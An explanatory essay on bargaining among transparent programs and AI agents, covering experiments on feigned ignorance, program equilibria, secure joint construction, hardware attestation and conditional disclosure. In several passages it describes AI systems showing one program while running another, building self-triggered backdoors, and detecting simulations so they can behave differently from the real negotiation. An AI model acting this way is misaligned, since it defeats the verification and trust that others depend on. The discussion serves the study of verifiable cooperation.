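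In *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006) report an experiment in which 60 people, mostly students at Humboldt University in Berlin, bargained over 100 points for 60 rounds. A computer showed the first mover's demand to the second mover with a probability of 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%, and both players knew the probability. A second mover who saw the demand could accept or reject it, while one who didn't see it made their own demand.

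| Chance that the demand is seen | Average first demand | Average demand by second movers who didn't see it | No deal when seen | No deal when not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.6 | 44.9 | 22% | 43% |
| 70% | 55.7 | 47.8 | 11% | 38% |
| 30% | 50.5 | 49.0 | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 50.3 | 49.5 | 0% | 7% |

First movers asked for more when they were more likely to be seen, and the largest increase came between 30% and 70%, a range that includes 5/9. Their reluctance to ask for slightly more than 50 also fits the calculation. If second movers who can't see the demand ask for 50 and those who can see it always accept, a demand for 60 averages 54 points at a 90% chance of being seen but only 42 at 70%. The median demand was 60 at 90% and 50 at every lower probability.

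But the formula also gives a demand of 90 points at both 70% and 90%, and almost nobody demanded that much. The model Fischer and colleagues used predicted average demands of 77 and 91. Second movers who saw greedy demands rejected many of them, and first movers seem to have learned from this. At the 90% level, their demands fell by about a tenth of a point per round.

The last two columns give a practical example of Neyman's comparison. First movers chose a demand without knowing whether the computer would reveal it, so both groups of second movers faced the same kind of demand. At the 90% level, second movers who saw the demand ended without a deal about half as often as those who didn't.

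### What keeping up the pretence costs

Feigning ignorance does Ann no harm while Bob believes her, because he demands five and she would have demanded five anyway. She runs into difficulty when he demands nine, either because he suspects that she is reading his code or because he wants to find out whether she is.

If Ann really couldn't see Bob's demand, she would ask for five dollars and get nothing, without knowing that she could have had one. If she is only pretending, she knows she can still get a dollar, though taking it would show that she read his demand. Asking for five would protect her story but leave her with nothing, and the story can't change his demand, which is already binding. Unless they will meet again, she is better off taking the dollar. Bob can predict this, so a mere claim that she hasn't looked shouldn't deter him.

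She has a reason to hold out when they bargain repeatedly. Suppose Bob tests her by demanding nine dollars in a share *t* of the rounds and five in the rest. If she always demands five, she averages 5(1 − *t*) dollars a round. If she gives way, he will demand nine every time and she will get one dollar a round. Holding out is better for her as long as he tests her in fewer than 80% of the rounds.

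To keep up the pretence, Ann has to ignore almost everything she learns. She can't take the dollar when Bob demands nine, and she can't often take six when he demands four, because a run of matched demands would reveal that she can see his number. If Bob chose between four and five by tossing a coin, a player who couldn't see his number would match it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. To pretend successfully, Ann would thus have to behave like an agent bound to demand five, which is the fourth case in the table.

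In 2009 Nesov suggested that an agent could avoid being exploited by choosing its plan as if it hadn't yet learned anything. Dai answered that he had no reason to believe an agent that claimed to do this, since it would benefit from being believed even if the claim were false. Nesov added that even a convincing proof that the agent used this general method wouldn't achieve much, because the other side needs to know what the agent will do in the specific case.

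Bob can resolve many of these doubts by reading Ann's code, which puts her at a disadvantage if she is feigning ignorance. If her program sends a message denying that it has read his demand and then takes whatever he leaves, he can find the line that makes it give way and ignore the message. Ann is still protected only if her program has no means of receiving his demand, or receives it and doesn't give way. The difference doesn't matter to Bob, because both programs respond to a demand for nine by demanding five.

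### Proofs that the receiver can't refuse

Bob's program can exploit a reader only if his commitment reaches her. Dai raised this as a problem for Freaky Fairness, the algorithm that shares winnings among exact copies of itself. If an AI can prove its source code to another, and the receiver cannot deny having received the proof, the sender should rewrite itself to insist on an unfair agreement and send the proof at once. The receiver has to accept if the sender is first.

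Another participant replied that only a receiver that follows causal decision theory has to accept. An AI wouldn't send such a proof if it knew that most others would refuse the agreement even when refusing left them worse off. But Dai was interested in causal agents because Slepnev's result had seemed to show that even they could cooperate if they could prove their code to each other. He concluded that the method of proof mattered, and described two trustworthy devices to explain the difference.

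With the unilateral device, Bob enters a text, and the device passes it to Ann along with a 1 if it is his source code and a 0 if it isn't, so Bob decides what Ann learns. With the consensual device, Bob and Ann each enter a text, and the device sends both of them a 1 only if the texts are identical and match his source code. If Ann enters the text of Freaky Fairness, she finds out whether Bob is running it, but she can't find out that he has committed to demanding nine, because she never entered a program that does so. Bob therefore can't use the device to force such a commitment on her.

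Slepnev objected that a party could still cheat by being "out of town" when the 1 arrived. In his example, a player plants a bug in the tournament software so that his own program receives slightly garbled copies of everyone else's code, then submits an honest cooperative program. The other programs identify it as a cooperator and cooperate. His program receives texts that don't match its own, classifies the other programs as defectors and plays to win.

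Dai's first remedy was for Ann's program to query Bob's about whether it had classified hers as a defector. Both programs would be written to answer truthfully. Slepnev pointed out that Bob would then have a reason to be out of town for this exchange too, and for any later message meant to confirm it. A person can miss a message to avoid an unfair demand, but also to cheat on a fair deal.

Slepnev compared the difficulty to the two generals problem from computer science. Two armies will win only if they attack together, but their messengers may be captured. A general who proposes a time to attack needs to know that the message arrived, the other needs to know that the reply arrived, and so on. No fixed number of messages makes both certain.

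Dai then proposed a protocol that settles for a very small chance of failure. The two programs share a secure channel. Either owner can cut it at any time, but neither can read, insert, delete or reorder the messages. It works as follows:

1. One program sends a 1 or a 0, chosen at random.
2. Each program answers every message with another 1 or 0. The number of 1s it has sent may never exceed the number it has received by more than one.
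3. A program that receives *N* 1s before a time limit treats the other as a cooperator. Otherwise it treats the other as a defector.

To cheat, Bob has to cut the channel after Ann's program has received its last 1 but before his own has. He can't read the messages, so he has to guess when to cut it, and his chance of guessing correctly goes to zero as *N* grows. The chance probably falls slowly. If the messages behave roughly like coin tosses, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many messages. Dai offered the protocol only to show that the problem could be solved, and thought more efficient ones might exist.

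### Imitating a stubborn player

A player can also feign an inability to respond. If Ann gives way to the rock with "take 9" written on it because nobody designed it to exploit her, Bob has a reason to make his program look like a rock. Nesov argued that this kind of disguise makes every simple program suspect, which led him to describe the configurations that get to move first as "a limited resource".

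The earlier calculation for probabilistic refusal shows roughly how limited feigned ignorance is. Ann gains by refusing demands for nine dollars if more than about 10% of the opponents who make them would settle for five once they knew that she refused. If a population contains 90 real rocks, she will keep giving way as long as there are no more than about ten imitators. Beyond that number, she earns more by refusing, and neither the imitators nor the rocks can count on getting nine dollars.

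*Bargaining and Reputation* (Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, 2000) analyzes how imitation affects bargaining that takes time. Two players make demands, and each waits for the other to give way. A few players are stubborn and never give way. The rest, the ordinary players, can give way whenever they like, but until they do, nobody can tell them from the stubborn ones.

Suppose both players demand six of the ten dollars, and each minute of delay reduces the money's value by 1%. An ordinary player who gives way now gets four dollars. Waiting another minute costs that player four cents but gains two dollars if the opponent gives way in the meantime. The expected gain equals the cost if the opponent gives way with a probability of 2% per minute, and in equilibrium ordinary players on both sides give way at random at this rate.

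The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is that they are stubborn. If 1% of players are stubborn at the start, the chance that a remaining player is stubborn reaches 10% after almost two hours. It reaches 100% after nearly four hours, because every ordinary player has given way by then. An ordinary player earns four dollars on average, the same as by giving way immediately, because the losses from delay cancel any gain from imitating a stubborn player.

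Imitating a greedier type doesn't help much either. If one player demands six dollars and the other five, the balance requires the first to give way at 4% per minute and the second at 5%, so the player who asks for less becomes convincing sooner. To make up for this, an ordinary player who asked for six has to give way at the start about 60% of the time, or 94% of the time if only one player in a million is stubborn. That player averages five dollars, no more than they would get by conceding at once. As stubborn types become very rare, two equally patient players who can choose among many demands to imitate end up close to an even split.

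This kind of bargaining depends on ordinary and stubborn players looking alike. If Ann and Bob can read each other's programs, Bob can't pass for stubborn with a program that would eventually give way. He has to submit one that never will, and he then gets nothing if Ann has done the same.

### Ignorance as an excuse

People can also benefit from ignorance because others blame them less. In *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) separated ignorance that people chose from ignorance imposed on them. They had 592 participants in Cologne play a one-off ultimatum game with two possible offers. Option A paid the proposer €6 and option B paid €4. A random draw determined whether the responder got €1 from A and €5 from B, or the reverse. If the responder refused, both got nothing. The responder always knew the result of the draw.

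The interesting case is the one in which A leaves the responder with €1. Acceptance of that offer depended on what the proposer knew and how the proposer had come to know it:

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Responders accepting €1 |
|---|---|
| The experimenters had told the proposer the draw | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| The experimenters had kept the proposer ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| The proposer had chosen to look | 14 of 35 (40%) |
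| The proposer had chosen not to look | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| The proposer was ignorant, perhaps by choice | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Nothing about whether the proposer had looked | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Proposers earned more when the experimenters kept them ignorant of the draw (€5.69 on average) than when the experimenters told them the draw (€5.19). Nearly all the ignorant proposers offered option A, and nearly all the responders accepted it.

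About a quarter of proposers who had the choice declined to look, even though looking was free. One explained that not looking gave them "an excuse for offering option A". Responders seemed to accept the excuse to some extent, as 58% accepted the €1 offer from a proposer who hadn't looked, compared with 40% from one who had. But only 12 responders faced a proposer who hadn't looked, so the difference could easily be chance. Answers to a hypothetical question are better evidence. Of the 35 responders who faced a proposer who had looked, 14 accepted the €1 offer, but 21 said they would have accepted it from one who hadn't.

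Even so, choosing ignorance was not a good way to make money. Responders accepted every fair offer from proposers who had looked, so a proposer who looked and picked the option that was better for the responder in the difficult case would have averaged €5. At the observed acceptance rates, a proposer who chose not to look and offered A would have averaged €4.75, while one who was prevented from looking and offered A would have averaged about €5.80.

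The version in the fifth row of the table comes closest to feigned innocence. An attempt to look failed half the time, and responders couldn't tell a proposer who had tried from one who hadn't. Of the 31 ignorant proposers in the difficult case, 18 had tried to look and 13 had not. Responders accepted 68% of the €1 offers from this group, against 40% from proposers who had looked successfully. Here, too, proposers who hadn't tried to look benefited from being indistinguishable from those who had tried and failed. Ignorant proposers earned €5.20 on average and informed ones €4.83, but part of the gap arose because 17 of the 42 informed proposers gave up €2 to make the fair offer.

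These proposers lacked information about what the responder would receive. They were not avoiding a commitment the responder had made to exploit them. A program that maximizes its own payoff would accept €1 from anyone, so the excuse would not affect its decision.

The effect of ignorance also depends heavily on what the bargainer doesn't know. Conrads and Irlenbusch mention a 1982 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers to opponents they knew were unaware of how much money there was to divide. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2025), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, likewise found that when players had less information, offers were less generous and unfair offers succeeded more often.

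In some settings, bargainers benefit from being visibly informed. In *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency*, Gehrig, Güth and Levínský (2003) let proposers buy information about what responders would receive if bargaining failed. When responders could see whether the proposer had bought it, they accepted more offers, and the information was worth more to both individuals and the group. *On the Value of Transparency and Information Acquisition in Bargaining* (2019), by the same three researchers, reports the same pattern. One likely reason the result differs from the demand game is that the responders had not chosen their outside options. Bob can write down nine because he knows that Ann will read it, but a responder who knows the proposer will look still can't acquire a better alternative.

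Responders avoid information too. In a 2024 online experiment with 1,370 people in the United States, some responders at first saw only the amount offered to them. A responder offered ten cents, for example, knew that the proposer had started with either 20 cents or a dollar, and could find out which for free. About 53% chose not to find out. These responders rejected 6% of the unfair offers, compared with 39% for those who chose to find out and 19% for those who were shown the starting amount without having to ask.

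The rejection rate among everyone who could choose whether to look was 21%, which did not differ significantly from the 19% among those who had no choice. It seems more likely that people who intended to punish unfair offers looked and the others stayed ignorant than that ignorance made people more forgiving. Their ignorance also couldn't deter proposers, who never learned which responders had looked. At the observed rejection rates, a proposer who kept 90 cents of a dollar averaged about 64 cents whether or not responders could choose not to know.

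## What can be proved about an agent, and how much disclosure is enough

Bob can read all of Ann's code and still not know what she will do, because the code itself doesn't prove that she will run it.

### The program on display and the program that acts

Nisan Stiennon describes a simple fraud in a comment included in *Proof of Collusion*, an online post about how AI systems might come to trust each other. An AI shows another AI the proof-based program DUPOC as its own source code, wins that AI's cooperation, and then defects. The victim's proofs were correct, but they were about DUPOC, which the first AI wasn't running. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds that the code might also be genuine when its owner shares it but have changed by the time it matters.

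The temptation is different when Ann and Bob divide ten dollars. If she displays a program that demands five, and he therefore demands five, she gains nothing by secretly running another, since five is her best response. He should doubt her threats, though. Suppose she displays a program that always demands nine but runs one that reads his demand and takes whatever he leaves. If he believes the display, he demands one and she gets nine. If he ignores it and demands five, she still gets five, whereas a real commitment to nine would have left both with nothing.

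So Bob should give no more weight to a fixed demand he can't verify than Schelling's seller gives to a buyer who merely announces a limit. Unfortunately, the same doubt applies to fair programs. The copy-matching program discourages Bob from demanding seven only if he believes it would answer with ten.

### Building a new agent together

In the 2009 discussion of Freaky Fairness, Dai proposed a way for two AIs to cooperate without knowing anything about each other's existing code:

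1. They bargain until they agree on a decision procedure for a new AI.
2. They build the new AI together, and each watches the whole construction to make sure that it follows the agreed procedure.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the new AI and shuts down.

The old programs no longer matter because the old agents have no resources left to act with. An AI that wants to stay separate could instead rebuild itself from scratch while the other AI watches. Dai called the technology both methods require "secure joint construction".

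Slepnev asked for a version simple enough to program, and Dai described a trusted construction service. Each player sends it a text, and it builds one machine for each different text it receives. Players then choose whether to hand their resources to a machine, which then makes their moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Bob can both send a program that cooperates if everyone has handed over their resources and defects otherwise. If both hand over their resources, each gets 3. If Ann keeps control of her own move, Bob's machine defects and she gets at most 2.

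This model assumes a trustworthy builder, so it shows what secure construction would achieve but not how to do it. Bob would still have to check that Ann had transferred everything, because a hidden copy of her program or an undeclared bank account would let her keep acting after the merger. He would also have to understand the new machine well enough to notice a flaw she had slipped into the design. They also have to agree on what the machine will do, so they still have to bargain over the division.

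### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Stiennon thinks an agent could combine several kinds of hardware security to prove that it is running the program it disclosed. A secure enclave, which is part of a chip, runs a program in isolation and can certify which program it is running. Secure boot prevents a machine from starting with unapproved software. Both depend on the chip, so someone would also have to audit the factory and check the chip's design.

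Each safeguard relies on another, and the chain ends with people inspecting a factory. Even a perfect enclave certifies only that a certain program is running. Bob also needs to know that the program's decision, and not a later instruction from Ann, will determine where the money goes.

With a zero-knowledge proof, Ann can convince Bob that a statement about her program is true without revealing anything else about it. For example, she might prove that it accepts an even split without disclosing the lowest offer it would take. With a probabilistically checkable proof, Bob can be almost certain that the proof is valid after checking a few randomly chosen bits, which could help if a proof about a large AI system were too long to read.

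These methods make a proof private or quick to check, but Ann must first have a proof. Proving how a neural network will behave is much harder than proving how a ten-line program will, and one reader of *Proof of Collusion* expects it to remain extremely hard. The post itself warns that an AI could build a backdoor into itself, a hidden behavior that only a rare input triggers and that no feasible search would find. It suggests letting the other side retrain the AI in encrypted form to remove any backdoors. The post presents these ideas as unfinished, and it's best to treat its proposals for neural networks as conjectures.

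### When a change goes unseen

If Ann can't prove everything about her program, it matters how much Bob really needs to know. The framework that Duclaux and colleagues published in November 2026 makes this a precise question. In their version of the program game, a program doesn't receive the other side's code. It receives a belief, which is a probability for each program that the other side might have submitted. A transparency map, written τ, determines which belief each program produces:

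*a*₁ = *p*₁(τ₁(*p*₂))  and  *a*₂ = *p*₂(τ₂(*p*₁))

If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the true program, this is the ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the other side submits, it carries no information about the other program, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move.

Between these extremes, the important question is whether a player can change what her program does without changing what the other side learns. Ann has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive, and any move she might want to make, there is a substitute program that

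- produces the same belief in Bob's program as the original, and
- makes the move she wants when it receives that belief.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game, leaving aside equilibria in which players randomize. Suppose Ann and Bob are in equilibrium but her move isn't a best response to his. She could then submit a substitute program that makes the better move. Bob's program would receive the same belief and make the same move as before, so she would gain, which can't happen in equilibrium. Her move must therefore be a best response, and by the same reasoning so must his.

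In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. If even one player can deviate undetected, that player will defect in any such equilibrium, and the other then does better by defecting too.

The results are better in the demand game. All eleven efficient splits remain possible, and some wasteful outcomes disappear. For example, two copy-matching programs can no longer sustain demands of four each, because either player could now demand six without being noticed. Ann also can no longer show Bob that she has fixed her demand at seven, since anything he can learn about her program is compatible with every demand she might make.

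If Bob can only test Ann's program as a black box, by running it on a set of test cases, she can submit one that behaves well on all of them and does whatever she likes on any other input. The tests protect him only if her program can't tell them apart from the real negotiation.

The theorem's condition is strict, though. Because Ann has eleven possible demands, every group of programs that Bob can't tell apart must contain at least eleven programs. If he can detect some changes in her behavior but not others, the theorem doesn't apply, and cooperation may or may not survive.

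### How much transparency cooperation needs

To study these intermediate cases, Duclaux and colleagues computed the outcomes of a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs. One always cooperates and one always defects. DUPOC and CUPOD search for proofs, and the other four respond to how the opponent behaves against simple test programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1.

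With full transparency, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which both players always cooperate. In every such cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9. No other program has to appear in all of them.

The researchers then used replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, usually alongside the unconditional cooperator and a program that treats its opponent as the opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator. When the researchers added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one proof-based program, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

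The model of partial transparency gives each program a belief concentrated on programs similar to its true opponent, with similarity measured by either behavior or code structure. The transparency level is the average share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Each program also has a caution level, and it cooperates only if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with reaches that level.

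| Caution level | Transparency needed, similarity of behavior | Transparency needed, similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With 80% caution and similarity of behavior, every equilibrium is mutual defection at 47% transparency, but at 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled endlessly and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

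So programs can cooperate without identifying each other exactly, if they accept some risk of being wrong. DUPOC's main attraction is that it never cooperates with a defector under full transparency. Under partial transparency it can, if its belief favors cooperative programs.

The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an unsolved question in logic. A program sometimes has to prove that another program's proof search will fail, and nobody knows how long such a proof has to be. The figures above assume that it is too long for the program to find. If the proof is short enough to find, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but the more cautious programs can also sustain it in some ranges of low transparency and then lose it as transparency rises, so more disclosure doesn't always help.

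### Cooperation based on a single number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) reduce disclosure to one number that measures how different the two programs are. They do this partly because full transparency would require at least one neural network to take in another at least as large as itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

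In the main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. Each player submits only a threshold, and its program cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

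If Ann and Bob both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. Suppose Ann lowers her threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, which creates a gap of 0.1. Her program now defects whenever the error is above 0.8, which is 20% of the time, and Bob's defects whenever it is above 0.9, which is 10% of the time. In this game, defecting is worth 1 to Ann whatever Bob does, and his cooperation is worth 3 to her. She gains an average of 0.2 from her own defections and loses 0.3 from Bob's, so her average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

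This works because Ann can't defect more often without increasing the difference that Bob's program observes. If she could edit her program to defect more while keeping that difference the same, Bob's program couldn't detect the change.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. A signal with only two values, "similar" and "different", can sustain any outcome that gives both players at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves, which is as much as full transparency allows. However, this requires someone to tailor the measure of difference to the desired outcome.

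With a more natural measure, the players have fewer outcomes to disagree about. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in some symmetric games, any efficient equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, and no other equilibrium is better for either. The measure has to treat the players alike and be lowest for exact copies, and very different programs must be able to behave in any way without revealing more about themselves. The theorem covers the Prisoner's Dilemma above because each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does, but it doesn't cover the demand game, where Ann's demand for six gets her six dollars or nothing depending on Bob's demand.

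A further experiment tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. It used a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection pays −5 each. Two networks took turns improving their responses to each other. In all 26 runs without prior training, the networks generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network was first trained separately to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The two networks' payoffs typically differed by about 0.04. Much of the cooperation they had learned at first disappeared once they trained against each other.

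### When the programs are still learning

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, give a mathematical account of when learners that can see inside each other will move toward cooperation. Each player chooses a number θ, which stands for the adjustable weights of a learned system. Ann's program cooperates with probability

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*)

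and Bob's does the same with the two numbers exchanged. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The coupling γ is how strongly each program responds to the other's number, and it is zero if neither responds at all. Each player repeatedly adjusts θ in whichever direction increases that player's own payoff.

Suppose both numbers start near zero, so that each program cooperates about half the time. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 5 and 0, Ann's program averages 3.5 when it defects and 1.5 when it cooperates, so cooperating costs her 2. But if she raises her number, Bob's program also becomes more cooperative, by γ times as much as hers. His cooperation is worth 3 to her on average. She therefore gains by raising her number if 3γ is more than 2, or γ is above 2/3. In general, the threshold is

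γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)

where *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection, *T* from defecting alone, and *S* from cooperating alone. If mutual defection pays 1 instead of 2, the threshold falls to 3/7. In simulations of four games, learners switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted values.

The threshold determines only the initial direction of learning. In the game with a threshold of 3/7, full cooperation is not an equilibrium at a coupling of 0.7, because either player could gain about one point by choosing a less cooperative number. At a coupling of 1.5, neither player can gain by doing so.

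That stability arises partly because the model lets players choose only numbers from −5 to 5. If Bob chooses 5 and Ann chooses −5, then with a coupling of 1.5 her program still cooperates 92% of the time and his only 8%. She can't submit a program that simply defects, as she could in the program game. The result is therefore much more relevant to learned systems that unavoidably respond to each other than to agents who can choose a fixed demand.

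Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other. Players that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high payoffs, while those that started with no sensitivity to either number didn't reliably learn to cooperate. This fits the experiments with similarity, in which networks needed separate training before they could cooperate. In both cases, self-interested learners found it easier to keep a useful response to the other side than to discover one.

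### Paying to look

Kovařík and colleagues study games in which only one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what the other will do. In their main example, Ann, who can simulate, is deciding whether to let an AI from Bob's company manage her savings. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and Bob each gain $25,000. If it steals her savings, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $150,000. If she walks away, both get nothing.

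Without simulation, Bob would have the AI steal whenever Ann was likely to trust it, so she walks away. Now suppose she can simulate the AI for 7, and it can't tell a simulation from the real thing. Let *d* be the probability that the AI is set to steal. Her average payoffs are:

- trust blindly: 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d*
- simulate, and trust only if the AI cooperates: 25(1 − *d*) − 7

Ann does equally well by trusting blindly or simulating when *d*, the probability that the AI steals, is 7%. Bob gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Ann simulates. Stealing gets him 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so he does equally well by stealing or cooperating when she trusts blindly 1/6 of the time. In this equilibrium, she simulates 5/6 of the time and the AI steals 7% of the time. Ann averages 16.25 and Bob averages 25, so both do better than if she had walked away.

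Lowering the cost of simulation doesn't make Ann simulate more often. At a cost of 1, the AI steals only 1% of the time and Ann averages 23.75, but she still simulates 5/6 of the time because that rate keeps Bob indifferent. The old equilibrium also still exists, because if the AI steals at least 72% of the time, simulating it isn't worth a cost of 7, and Ann walks away without simulating.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap simulation can make both players better off in any game of this general kind, where the only obstacle is that one player can't trust the other. (The proof leaves out some games with tied payoffs.) In other games, the effects vary:

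- If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. Someone who has to keep a number secret from a guesser, for example, would prefer simulation to be impossible.
- Simulation can hurt the simulator even when it is free. In one game, Bob has a move that is best for him whatever Ann does, and her best response to it gives her 2 and him 1. If he expects her to simulate him, he can choose his other move, to which her best response gives her 1 and him 2.
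- Some games work best at an intermediate cost. One side would refuse to play if simulation never happened, and the other would refuse if it always did.

The game in which free simulation hurts Ann has the same logic as "return 9". Her loss also depends on the assumption, which Kovařík and colleagues make throughout, that a simulator always makes a best response to what it learns. This assumption excludes the policy of sometimes refusing unfair demands, which is meant to prevent this loss.

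Simulation can also hurt both sides. Suppose Ann proposes a joint business to Bob that would earn each of them 100. Bob would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Ann wouldn't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send her to prison. But if she can easily simulate Bob, she can learn the password and take his money. He expects this and turns down the business, so each of them misses out on 100. Bob's willingness to cooperate was never in doubt, but simulating him would also reveal his password.

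### Revealing a secret only to those who have committed

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies cases in which an agent has to reveal something to reach a deal, but revealing it would leave the agent exposed. In the main example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if Country 2 refuses, they go to war. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 could gain from a sneak attack on the right place, but would lose more by attacking the wrong one.

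Suppose the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and Country 2 has a 30% chance of winning if its army is weak and a 60% chance if it is strong. War is then worth an average of 20 to a weak Country 2 and 50 to a strong one. If Country 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that the army is strong, it can offer 50, which both types accept, and keep 50. Or it can offer 20, which only a weak Country 2 accepts. Country 1 then keeps 80 if Country 2 is weak and averages 30 from war if Country 2 is strong, for an overall average of 60. It therefore offers 20, and a strong Country 2 goes to war.

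A strong Country 2 could let in inspectors, but they would find its weak point along with its army. Country 1 would raise its offer to 50, no more than the war was worth to Country 2, and then attack the weak point as well. So Country 2 keeps its secret, and the two countries fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

Making disclosure conditional solves the problem. Country 2 binds itself to admit the inspectors only if Country 1 has bound itself to make a reasonable offer and not to attack the weak point. Suppose the agreed offers are 25 if the army is weak and 55 if it is strong. Country 2 then gets 5 more than before in either case, and Country 1's average rises from 60 to 63.

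The condition protects Country 2 because Country 1 learns nothing until it can no longer misuse the information. If Country 1 submits any other commitment, the inspectors stay out and it doesn't learn where the weak point is. This also makes refusing the deal less attractive, since Country 1 would have to face Country 2's response without that information.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such commitments. Players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them, whatever their private information, at least what they could expect if the others punished them without revealing anything. These outcomes include all the efficient ones. The theorem assumes that players can keep a secret but can't lie when they disclose it. If they could lie, a weak country would claim to be strong, and the deal would have to remove its reason to do so.

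Conditional disclosure matters when harmless information can't be revealed without dangerous information. If inspectors could assess the army without finding the weak point, a strong Country 2 would invite them in without conditions, and Country 1 would take a refusal as a sign of weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems may commonly have information that can't be separated in this way, because a neural network may not have separate parts that its owner could disclose one at a time.

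They also show how to do this by adapting Oesterheld's simulating program. Each program occasionally discloses its information unconditionally, and otherwise discloses only if the other program also discloses and keeps to the agreement. Another program can exploit the unconditional disclosures, but these are rare. All the programs draw on a shared source of random numbers, which is designed not to reveal how many simulations deep they are, because a program that could recognize a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real negotiation.

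## Why full transparency does not settle who gets what

Suppose Ann and Bob can each read the other's whole program and verify that it is the one that will run. They still have ten dollars to divide, and each wants a larger share.

The copy-matching program that protects an even split can also protect a very uneven one. With one line changed, it reads: "If the other's code equals mine, demand nine for Ann or one for Bob. Otherwise, demand ten." If both submit this program, Ann gets nine dollars and Bob gets one. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program demands ten and he gets nothing, so he does best by submitting the same program. This is a program equilibrium for the same reason as the even split.

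Programmers can adapt the proof-based and simulating programs in the same way, because they have to write in the split that each program will protect. The folk theorem for program games implies that readable programs can sustain all eleven efficient splits, as well as wasteful outcomes. Transparency therefore makes more agreements possible for Ann and Bob but does not give them a way to choose one.

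### Two fair-minded programs that get nothing

Suppose Ann and Bob earned the ten dollars by selling lemonade. Ann worked six of the ten hours, and Bob paid for 60% of the supplies. Ann thinks they should divide the money by hours worked, and Bob thinks they should divide it by what each spent. Each sincerely believes six dollars is a fair share, and each submits a program that demands six dollars and rejects any claim above four.

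Each program reads the other's code and correctly predicts that the other will demand six. Neither contains an instruction to back down, so the demands total twelve and both players get nothing. More disclosure wouldn't help, because each program can already read all of the other's code.

Either player would have done better with a program that demanded four, but they had to choose their programs before seeing each other's. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show that the same thing can happen to players who care only about their own payoffs. Their example has two AI assistants scheduling a meeting, but it works equally well with dollars.

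Ann thinks Bob has probably submitted a program that gives way to a fixed demand of six but demands six from everyone else. If she is right, a fixed demand of six earns her six dollars, and any other program earns her at most four. If he has instead submitted a fixed six, hers earns nothing, and she could have had four. A fixed six therefore earns her more on average if the probability that he will give way is above 2/3. If Bob thinks the same about her, both submit a fixed six and earn nothing.

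Slepnev made a related point in the discussion where he introduced "return 9". Another participant had developed a program that cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma by using proofs instead of copy-matching, and hoped to extend it to other games. Slepnev objected that "fairness and enforcement are orthogonal issues" and that using proofs only replaced one method of enforcement with another.

Slepnev also argued that the problem would be hard to avoid. Suppose someone wrote a program that maximized its own payoff well in every game and could cooperate with copies of itself. Running it against itself would then produce a standard "fair" outcome for any game. Slepnev thought such a universal standard was very unlikely to exist, and therefore so was the program. Participants also discussed a 1953 paper in which Nash derived a single fair solution for two-player games, but attempts to obtain that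 solution from payoff maximization alone had failed.

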